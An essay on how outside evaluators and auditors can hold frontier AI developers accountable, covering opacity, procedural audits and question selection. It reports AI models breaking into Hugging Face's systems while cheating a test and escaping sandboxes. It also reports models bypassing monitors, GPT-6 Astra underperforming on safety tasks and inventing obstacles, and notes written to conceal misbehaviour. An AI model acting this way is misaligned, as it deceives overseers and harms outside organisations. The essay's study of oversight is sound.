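# Outside auditors and evaluators of frontier AI developers, and what accountability requires of them

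## What accountability means and who examines AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Among the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. These companies publish safety documents that describe what a model can do, how it might cause harm, and which safeguards the company has put around it. Outside readers can check very little of this. One reason, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows this information to outside examiners and has them report their evidence and conclusions.

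An evaluator is an outside body that examines a developer's models, safeguards or practices. An auditor is an evaluator that checks the developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. In everyday use, people often don't distinguish between the two. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary document at the White House in September 2026, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording allows either one. Whether either makes a company accountable depends on what accountability means.

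### Actor and forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government, defines accountability narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, a supervisory agency or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this relation accountability as a mechanism. It distinguishes it from accountability as a virtue, the sense in which people praise anyone who behaves openly and fairly as "accountable". The mechanism is more useful here because an observer can check an arrangement for each part and identify what is missing, while the virtue is hard to test.

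The parts of accountability are information, questioning with judgement, and consequences. Bovens does not consider voluntary disclosure enough. He treats transparency as a prerequisite of accountability, because openness alone does not put any particular body in a position to scrutinise. A developer that publishes two hundred pages about a new model has been transparent but has not yet answered to anyone. Bovens defines consequences broadly, including fines, criminal penalties, a minister's resignation, a blocked decision and bad publicity. Consequences need not follow, but the possibility that they will distinguishes being held to account from passing on information without commitment.

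Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies nearly the same definition to AI. A forum must be able to request information, discuss it with the agent and sanction the agent, and there is no accountability without sanctions. His historical model is the Magna Carta of 1215. The English barons elected twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could take a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by the barons' armed force. In Kun's account, the agent is sometimes the AI system and sometimes the people responsible for it. When outsiders examine developers, the company is the agent that has to answer.

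Kun notes that work on accountable AI usually concentrates on the request for information and the reply, and often leaves out the debate between the two sides. He also points out that powerful actors may refuse to cooperate. Makers of networking equipment submit to compatibility tests because nobody buys a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices, and car owners submit to inspections because the law requires them to. Kun judges that neither market pressure nor law is yet strong enough to reliably subject AI products to similar checks.

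### Why the evaluator is usually not the forum

An AI evaluator can question a developer and reach a judgement, but unlike the barons, it has no power to enforce it. It cannot fine the company or stop it from releasing a model. A regulator, a legislature, a court, or the public has to act on what it finds. Bovens describes the same division of labour in government, where ombudsmen and many audit offices expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament enforces them by pressing the minister, who presses the heads of the agencies.

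Bovens counts auditors and inspectors as "administrative" forums, and an evaluator can bring about one consequence, bad publicity, by publishing. But the audit offices he has in mind often work under specific statutes and prescribed norms, while evaluators of AI developers mostly come in by agreement with the company. His scheme also allows for obligations that the actor imposes on itself, such as voluntary audits, but a company that took on such an obligation by itself can also narrow it or let it lapse. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said in an interview with Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts".

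Accountability has to be tested in two relationships. In the first, the developer answers to the evaluator, who must be able to get the information it asks for and challenge the developer's replies. In the second, the evaluator reports to the public or a regulator, who must receive the findings in a form they can act on. Either relationship can fail while the other works. The public learns nothing from an evaluator that has full access but may not publish what it finds. Freedom to publish adds little if the evaluator has seen only what any customer can see. Technical opacity, the difficulty of seeing or understanding how a model comes to act as it does, makes accountability harder in both relationships.

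The second relation can also involve more than one forum. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, began to arrange a six-week examination inside OpenAI in November 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will get a report from which OpenAI may first ask to remove confidential material. Transluce describes the committee as an independent oversight body, but the committee belongs to the organisation under examination and will see more than the public does.

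### The kinds of examination and who carries them out

The oldest and most common kind of examination is testing a model before release. Evaluators give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse what it does, as NPR explains. Some tests measure its capabilities, for instance in hacking or biology. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things it wasn't asked to do. The results can lead the developer to add safeguards, disclose a problem or postpone the release.

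Several organisations do this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit best known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for deception and for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues an aim its developer did not intend. In July 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with recent predecessors and its own earlier versions (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits these two bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed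 before launch, which is about the best evidence that such tests make a difference.

A second kind of work is reviewing a developer's risk report, which is its written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptable. The evaluator works much like a referee for a scientific paper, but may also ask to see what the report leaves out. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025, the company supplied existing internal materials, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees, all of them nonpublic. Evaluators later reviewed the section on the automation of AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. They had a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated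 R&D" section* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026) reports that SecureBio has taken on the review of the chapter about chemical and biological weapons in the company's August 2026 report.

An incident calls for work closer to accident investigation than to testing, because the harmful act has already happened. Investigators look for its causes in transcripts, training conditions and employees' memories. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then investigated what the agents had done and why. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent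 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). By October METR was also investigating cases in which Anthropic's models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reported.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to staff and internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. The following month it gave a six-person METR team a place in its offices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a laboratory that studies the internal workings of models. Embedding is useful because the team can follow a model as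 it is developed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its six-person team will spend four months studying whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire differs from the others because the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). It will also publish findings, but much of its work looks more like help for the developer than a report to a forum.

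### Evaluation and audit

The most ambitious form of examination covers the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues call it frontier AI auditing and define it as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep and secure access to non-public information.

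They distinguish between verification, evaluation, assessment and audit. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An assessment may involve either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment by a qualified party that gives assurance that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both.

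Suppose a developer says that the public cannot use its new model for serious hacking. An evaluator might give the model a hundred hacking tasks, with the safeguards on and then off, and report how many it completed each time. The results may be alarming, but the evaluator need not say whether the company kept its word or followed its own rules. An auditor would have to judge that by checking that the safeguards in the test are the ones running in the product, reading the company's policy on what level of hacking ability rules out a release, and finding out who approved the launch and on what evidence. An audit therefore needs a standard to judge the company against, and if the standard is vague, even a diligent auditor can conclude little.

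Brundage and colleagues propose this wider scope because they think risk comes from the combination of software, computing hardware and the way a company governs itself, and because a model can do harm without being released. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour of the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, though neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their sense did not exist as of December 2025, yet they count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at level one. These statements are consistent only if level one is a first step towards the auditing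 they describe and does not yet qualify as it. Brundage's institute, AVERI, works on standards for such audits but, as Kahn reported, has no plans to conduct them.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, roughly as in financial auditing. They doubt that governments can hire and retain enough specialists to keep up with the industry, but they also think a purely private system would lack democratic accountability. Under their proposal, the public supervisor would be a forum in the sense used above, with legal powers that the auditors lack.

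### From model tests to embedded teams

Outside examination of AI developers has expanded since 2023. OpenAI let outsiders test early versions of GPT-4, which it launched in March of that year, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. One of the testers was a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR. The team cautioned that it could not reliably judge the model's risky abilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes this warning and describes METR's early work with developers as informal pilots. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed a wider group of testers for its o3 model, made up of the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said that outside testers had received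 both early versions and the candidates for launch. Reviews of risk reports also began that year. The Hugging Face break-in brought investigators on site in the summer of 2026, and within months Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised outsiders access like that of an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that OpenAI's programme fell well short of the promise.

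Through all of this, examiners have had the same four tasks. They have to know enough about the technology and the company to ask the questions that matter. They have to obtain the evidence and judge whether it supports the developer's claims. They also have to communicate with the people they examine, who often know what an outsider would not think to look for, and with the forum that has the power to act.

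## How technical opacity changes accountability

All four tasks are harder when the system under examination is opaque, but people use "opaque" to describe several problems with different remedies. A court can order a company to hand over a document it is withholding, but the order won't help if nobody, including the company, can read the document.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a sociologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the learned system itself. Many later writers use this distinction.

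Secrecy is the most familiar kind of opacity. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker did not disclose the method. Journalists at ProPublica compared the program's scores with who had reoffended and accused it of bias against black defendants. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a trial court had not breached a defendant's rights by using a COMPAS score in sentencing him to six years in prison, although neither the court nor the defendant had seen how the program calculated the score.

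Even an observer who has all the material may lack the skill to use it. Busuioc doubts that a judge who receives a risk score can assess the data and assumptions behind it, and public bodies often lack the money to hire people who could. A legislative committee that receives a developer's safety document is in much the same position. It can build expertise by training its own staff. It can also rely on an evaluator to interpret the document, but then it has to trust the evaluator's interpretation.

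Complexity remains an obstacle even for an expert with full access. One of Burrell's examples is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe a 7 as a horizontal bar on top of a slanting stroke, but the network does not divide the task into bars, loops and strokes, and someone who prints out its internal numbers will not find them there. Busuioc explains that the algorithm learns from large amounts of training data which features of the input help it predict, and these need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Even the engineers who built the system cannot simply read them off. Busuioc was writing about networks with millions of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had 175 billion.

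Disclosure therefore makes a model less secret but no less complex. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, but having the weights is not enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Outsiders can use them to run useful experiments that they could not run on a closed model, but they still have to work out the explanation themselves.

### When the system itself misleads

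In all of Burrell's cases, an observer can hope that the system's behaviour today is a fair sample of its behaviour tomorrow. There is reason to add a fourth case, in which it is not. Kun compares some AI systems to Descartes' evil demon, which makes the world appear different from how it is. His examples include fake videos and bots that pose as human users and lie about who they are and what they are doing when asked. Usually a person intended the deception, so there is someone to blame. With frontier models, the developer may have neither intended nor noticed the misleading behaviour. A model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, or write out reasoning that omits what actually led to its answer.

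If a system behaves differently under test, running more tests makes the evaluator more confident of a wrong answer. Complexity alone doesn't cause this problem, because a thousand tests of a system that is merely hard to understand give a better estimate of its behaviour than a hundred.

| Source of opacity | Part of accountability it damages first | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: someone withholds what they know | Information | Publication, confidential access, or a legal power to demand documents |
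| Lack of skill: the observer cannot read the material | Questioning and judgement by the forum | Training, expert staff, or an evaluator who can interpret |
| Complexity: nobody can read the reasons from the system | Explanation, including the developer's own | Research on model internals, tests of behaviour, simpler models where they will do |
| Misleading behaviour: what the observer sees is unrepresentative | Information, and any judgement that relies on it | Records of real use, tests that resemble real use, evidence from internals |

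Real cases mix technical complexity with secrecy, and developers can easily use the first as an excuse for the second. A developer may be right that its model's weights are too complicated to explain, but that is no reason to withhold last month's test results from an evaluator who has asked for them.

### Why questioning suffers most

Busuioc applies Bovens's definition to algorithms. She finds that machine learning especially complicates explanation, the stage at which the forum can probe the logic of a decision. This also weakens the consequences stage. People who cannot find out why a system denied them bail or a benefit have little to contest, and without their complaints the officials who run the system may never learn that it is failing.

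One proposed way to explain an opaque algorithm is to use a second algorithm, an "explainer", to build a simpler model that imitates its behavior, such as a decision tree that a person can follow branch by branch. Busuioc reports the serious objection that the simpler model only approximates the original and may rely on different variables, so it may not show an official how the original reached its decision. When she wrote, there was also no common standard for what an explanation must contain and no serious way to measure how well people understand one, so a poor explanation could easily satisfy a law that grants a right to one.

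Questioning can also fail because the forum does not know there is anything to ask about. When ProPublica published its findings, the maker of COMPAS replied by appealing to a different standard of fairness. Researchers then showed that a risk score cannot satisfy both standards at once. The program's design had favoured one of them, and computer scientists argued about which one a court should want after courts were already using the scores. Developers of frontier models make similar choices. A model that refuses more dangerous requests will usually refuse more harmless ones as well, and somebody decides how to trade one off against the other. The people who made that decision can explain it even if the model's weights are opaque, but an outsider has to know they made it in order to ask.

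Opacity may also make people less inclined to question a system. Busuioc cites psychological research on "automation bias", the tendency to over-rely on what an automated system recommends, and concludes that a person assigned to check the system can end up providing little real protection.

She mainly recommends that public bodies prefer models whose workings people can follow, at least where liberty or welfare is at stake. She cites work in which models with two or three variables performed as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. This is good advice for bail, but it doesn't transfer to frontier AI, because nobody knows how to build a three-variable model that writes software or holds a conversation. A court can decline to use a frontier model, but an evaluator whose job is to examine one can't substitute a simpler model.

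### When the developer does not know either

The argument that opacity undermines accountability begins with the fact that ordinary audits rely on records made by people who understood the business and can explain what they recorded. Suppose a company's accounts show stock worth ten million pounds. The auditor compares that figure with invoices, delivery notes and a count in the warehouse. If a pallet is missing, she asks the warehouse manager. His explanation may be good or bad, but he knows what the entry should mean, and she can check what he says against the other evidence.

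A frontier model also comes with an enormous record, including its weights, its training data and logs of what it has written. But training adjusts the weights automatically, in a very large number of small steps, so that the model's outputs score better, and no engineer decides what any one weight is for. If an evaluator asks why the model deleted a file it had no permission to touch, the developer can hand over the complete record and still not know the reason. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not understand how their own systems work, and that this often alarms people outside the field. Researchers can trace some of the internal steps behind some answers, but they still cannot explain a great many others.

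That reply gives the forum no justification to assess. The forum also cannot be sure that a repair has worked, since further training may have removed the behaviour or only made it rarer in the situations the developer tried. And it cannot easily tell an honest "we do not know" from a negligent one, where nobody looked, or a false one, where somebody looked but the company does not want to say what they found. A missing explanation is a warning sign in a financial audit, but it is a much weaker one here, because even a careful and candid AI developer will be unable to explain many things.

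### Drugs, organisations and liability

The argument seems too broad, because societies hold people to account for many things that nobody fully understands. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to provide evidence from well-controlled trials that a drug is effective before they sell it, but it does not require them to explain how the drug works. By analogy, an evaluator could measure how often a model does something instead of asking why.

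The analogy with drug trials holds up to a point. A drug is the same substance in the trial and in the pharmacy, and regulators approve it for particular conditions, whereas developers revise their models every few months and users apply them to tasks that nobody listed in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as still immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on the prompt, the context and the tools connected to them. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

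Testing can also miss rare failures. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a model passes every test, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by the number of tests. After 3,000 clean tests, a model might still fail once in every 1,000 uses, which would mean ten thousand failures a day if people used it ten million times a day. Even this limit assumes that the tests are independent and resemble actual use. Drug regulators have the same problem and partly compensate by monitoring drugs after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale in the United States, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Discovering a danger that long after release would be a poor defence against an AI failure that could be catastrophic the first time it happened.

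Human organisations are opaque too. No auditor can look inside a manager's head, and large companies sometimes do things that no single person decided on. Courts and public inquiries therefore read minutes and emails and question witnesses, who risk prison if they lie under oath. A model can also produce an account of what it did, but nobody can punish it for perjury, and the account may not match what happened inside it. The people who trained the model and approved its release are ordinary witnesses, so it makes sense to direct most questions to them.

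Liability law can assign responsibility without a full explanation of what went wrong. Under strict product liability, a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Opacity can make both hard to prove. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers software, tries to address this by having courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Opacity then works against the manufacturer, which gives the company a reason to find out what its product does. However, liability usually comes after the harm, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

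### Answering for tests, decisions and ignorance

None of these arrangements requires the developer to understand how its model works internally. Even without that understanding, a developer can explain which tests it ran, what result would have stopped the release, who saw the results, who objected and who gave approval, because people made those decisions, usually in writing.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tentatively suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined badly. It was specific about the decision to launch. Automated tests and a user trial had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though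 some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off and the company had no release test for flattery. A forum can judge that decision without knowing anything about the weights. But OpenAI volunteered this account, and an outside examiner would want to hear from the testers directly.

A developer can be held accountable for its ignorance. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing frontier AI risk by whether they arise because scientists do not agree on an answer, because new practices conflict with established risk management, or because organisations have not done what everyone already agrees they should. The same sorting helps when a developer says it does not know why its model misbehaved. If an accepted method of finding out exists and the company did not use it, the company is at fault for not knowing. If nobody in the field could have found out, blaming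 the company for not knowing is pointless, and the evaluator should instead ask why it went ahead without knowing and whether it told anyone.

Busuioc likewise concludes that public officials remain accountable when they use a black-box system. The managers who buy it are responsible for having it independently vetted and monitored, and the staff who act on its output have to understand in broad terms how it can fail. Developers have an even stronger duty, because they chose to build the system and know more about it than any customer.

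Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, thinks the discussion focuses too much on opacity. *Algorithmic accountability in the making* treats accountability as a social practice that needs actors, forums, shared norms and sanctions, and argues that this practice does not yet exist for algorithms. That seems right. Even if every model became understandable tomorrow, there would still be no agreement on how much risk a developer may take or who may stop it. But opacity is part of the reason these norms are missing, because it is hard to agree on a safe level of something nobody can measure well. Ziosi and colleagues find that the science has not settled and that most AI-specific risk standards date from before frontier AI, when systems were narrower.

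### When checking procedures is worth having

Examiners can hold a developer accountable for process, by judging whether its tests and decisions were reasonable, or for outcomes, by judging what happened, however hard the company tried. When outcomes are difficult to observe, examiners tend to judge process instead, and Michael Power, an accounting professor, has described how that can go wrong.

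LSE, Power's university, describes auditing's historical role as a neutral one of gathering, evaluating and presenting evidence about an organisation. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999, first published 1997) argued that political demands for accountability had spread auditing far beyond this role and raised expectations that audits could not meet. Outsiders find it hard to check the quality of teaching or medical care, so auditors check whether the university or hospital has an internal system for monitoring quality, which is much easier. The organisation recasts its work in forms that an auditor can inspect. A clean audit may reassure the public even though it is only weak evidence about the teaching or care. Power added that audits impose their own values and often harm the organisations they examine.

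The same thing could happen at an AI developer. The company might promise to test every new model for hacking ability before release, and an auditor might confirm that the test took place, that the right manager signed the form and that the result was below the limit. All of this could be true even if the test was so easy to pass that every model of the past two years would have produced the same result. Or the company might assign its best staff to the audit paperwork, taking them away from looking for dangers that the audit does not cover.

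Power warns about what can happen but does not measure how often it does. In *The audit society – second thoughts* (2000), he accepted that many of his claims needed more empirical support, and that someone still had to show that the growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) discusses another complaint from his critics, that he had "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning that he drew his cases from places where what he wanted to explain had already happened. They also said he had no theory of the mechanism that keeps such auditing going.

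Checking procedures is most clearly useful when they have a proven link to the outcome. A hospital inspector can count how often staff wash their hands because handwashing is known to prevent infections. Few procedures in frontier AI have that kind of backing, so a certificate of compliance is worth less. Ziosi and colleagues include ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, among the standards they describe as primarily addressing narrow systems. A company could follow it faithfully and still leave the specific dangers of a frontier model largely unexamined.

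A procedure can be worth checking even without proof that it makes models safer, if it produces evidence about their safety. Requiring a developer to keep complete logs of what its models do internally doesn't make any model safer by itself, but it gives investigators records to examine after an incident. Requiring staff to write down what they expect from a test before running it makes a bad result harder to explain away. An auditor can verify compliance with both rules fairly easily, and the records remain useful if someone later asks a better question.

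Procedures also deserve attention when waiting for the outcome would be too dangerous. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, the examiner has to judge the developer's precautions before any harm occurs. That check is worth little unless the developer can fail it, so it helps to ask whether a test has ever delayed or changed a release and, if not, what result would. Someone also has to judge whether the test was hard enough and looked for the right danger, and reading the developer's own procedures manual is not enough to determine either.

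## Knowing which questions to ask

An evaluator cannot examine everything at a developer, so the choice of questions determines much of what the examination can find. Ziosi and colleagues place this choice in the planning stage of risk management and consider it a key step because it settles which harms get attention, whom to consult and how to measure success. Evaluators can draw questions from theories of how harm could happen, the developer's own safety policy, published standards, past incidents and the developer's staff, though all of these sources have gaps.

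### Where the questions come from

A harm model is a step-by-step account of how a system could cause damage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), for instance, sorts the ways people could lose control of an AI system by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun). An evaluator can assess severity by asking the developer which computers and accounts the model can reach, and persistence by asking who could shut it down and how long that would take. But a harm model covers only what somebody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues found a growing number of systematic lists of AI risks, yet most organisations still do not work through the ways people might misuse their systems.

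The developer's own safety policy gives more definite questions. Anthropic's policy, for example, includes an early-warning threshold for the risk that its models automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) could therefore address whether the company's models of mid-July had crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already done so. Because the company wrote the policy, however, evaluators get no question from it about a danger it leaves out, and only a vague question from a vague threshold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, METR's Ajeya Cotra argues that it is premature even to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone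 could cleanly confirm or refute.

One advantage of published standards is that the company under examination did not write them alone. Many start from a system's intended use. The US standards agency NIST wants organisations to specify why they are developing a system, who has a stake in it and the setting in which it will be used. This is easy for the maker of a program that schedules hospital appointments, but the maker of a frontier model cannot list the tasks that people will give it. If only the company's own staff use the model, questions about customers will not cover the main risk.

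Incidents can lead people to ask questions they would not otherwise have thought of. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies, according to *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* by the AI commentator Zvi. Anthropic could have searched its records earlier, but it did so only after another company's incident.

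Somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can learn from it. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026. In one, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, an unreleased model inserted stray instructions into its own working summaries on 18 July, and OpenAI discovered this on 9 August. OpenAI also cautioned that the six were individual cases and did not show how often such incidents happen. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases from internal safety testing in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. According to Axios's sources, most of the results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm. An evaluator who works from the published cases has a small sample that the developers selected.

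Staff often notice odd behaviour long before there is a name for it. OpenAI's researchers saw that GPT-6 Astra, when it worked on safety research, added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it the same kind of coding task with different descriptions. Zvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities work. Marcus Williams, whom Zvi quotes, saw no evidence that the model was doing this strategically. He thought a simpler explanation was that it found the tasks dubious and did not want to refuse openly.

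Outside researchers had worried for some time that models might sabotage safety work, but Zvi admits that checking for it had seemed rather paranoid. The people who used the model every day had a reason to check and knew which tasks to compare.

Employees see only their own part of a company, though, and those who want to raise an alarm may fear for their jobs. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, called for much stronger whistleblower protections to give the public some assurance that companies follow their own policies. Some people speak only after leaving. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that the problem is the companies' culture and that new rules alone will not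 fix it. That is a useful tip, but an evaluator would have to turn "culture" into something she can check, such as how often managers overruled a safety objection in the past year.

### Questions nobody outside can ask

Outsiders may fail to ask about something because they don't know it exists, as can easily happen with a developer's internal models. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. About two months later it disclosed that the model had caused problems serious enough for the company to take it offline while staff built new safeguards. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* describes a model that would circumvent its instructions and restrictions to finish a task. Between the two announcements, outsiders knew about the model only because of its mathematical result, and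 they might not have known there was a model to ask about without it.

Details of training can be even harder to guess. One of the six incidents in Mediafax's report involved Artifactory, an internal system at OpenAI. Models in training had used it to leave notes that agents in separate runs could read, and the agents used these notes to improve their own answers. OpenAI said that this could undermine the assumption that training and evaluation examples are independent. That assumption matters a great deal to an evaluator because if a hundred test runs can share notes, they may amount to far fewer than a hundred separate pieces of evidence, and a margin of error that treats them as separate will be too small. But she would be unlikely to ask about this unless she already knew that the runs could all reach the same system.

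Broad requests help somewhat. Without inside knowledge, an evaluator can ask for a list of every model in internal use that is more capable than the public ones, or for an account of what changed in training since the last release. But the reply will include only what the developer knows and is willing to share. Assurance checklists like those METR has given Anthropic have a related limit, because they can confirm only the assumptions the evaluator realised she was making.

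### METR's questions about misaligned behaviour

In 2026 METR published *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a proposal for what the public needs to learn about AI development inside companies. It covers misaligned behaviour (conduct the developer did not intend and would not want), safeguards against the company's own AI agents, and the acceleration of AI research by AI.

METR proposes that evaluators studying misaligned behaviour analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. The second step matters because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets scores, makes any high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model sometimes deletes test results that make its work look bad, and the developer lowers the score whenever an automatic detector catches it. The number of recorded incidents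 falls whether the model learns to stop deleting results or to delete them in ways the detector misses.

According to Mediafax's report on OpenAI's September disclosures, some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had written notes to themselves to conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour. OpenAI detected this in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent while training GPT-6 Astra. This eightfold drop may be a real improvement, but before relying on it, an evaluator would want to know whether the detector's results had affected either model's training. She could also run a different detector on the same summaries, or test a version of the model from before any correction. Cotra has the same doubt about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, because it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

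The safeguards area concerns whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. METR staff have spent three weeks at a time testing the internal monitoring at Anthropic and at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses at both, according to METR's *Updates*. The answer here affects the answer to the previous question, because a company can count only the incidents its monitoring detects.

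### How much faster AI makes AI research

METR's remaining question is how much automation is speeding up capability growth inside a developer. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them. In March 2025, METR had already urged the US government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores may not reflect how much work AI does in practice. The scores also don't show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether people can still oversee research that moves faster. One of the measures they propose instead is capital's share of research spending. If a company's research budget shifts from staff toward computing, AI may be taking over more of the work.

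The obvious way to measure how much AI speeds up programmers is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether a programmer may use AI on a given task. METR ran such trials but found that they stopped working well. Some programmers declined to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to help a lot, so the data probably understated the effect. Many had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret, as METR (2026) explained in its February progress report. Asking people how much faster they work is easy, but they have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. In an update the same month, METR (2026) listed shorter and more intensive experiments, better pay for participants, records of real use and more careful surveys as ways forward.

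Even a perfect measurement of programming speed would not answer the question. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, of which staff spend 50 writing code and 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, and research has sped up by a factor of about 1.8. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by

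1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding is half the work and AI speeds up nothing else, the overall speedup will stay below a factor of two, however fast the coding becomes. A developer's staff could truthfully say that they write code ten times as fast, and an evaluator who asked only about code would greatly overestimate the overall effect. The evaluator also has to ask what the remaining bottlenecks are and whether AI is starting to remove them.

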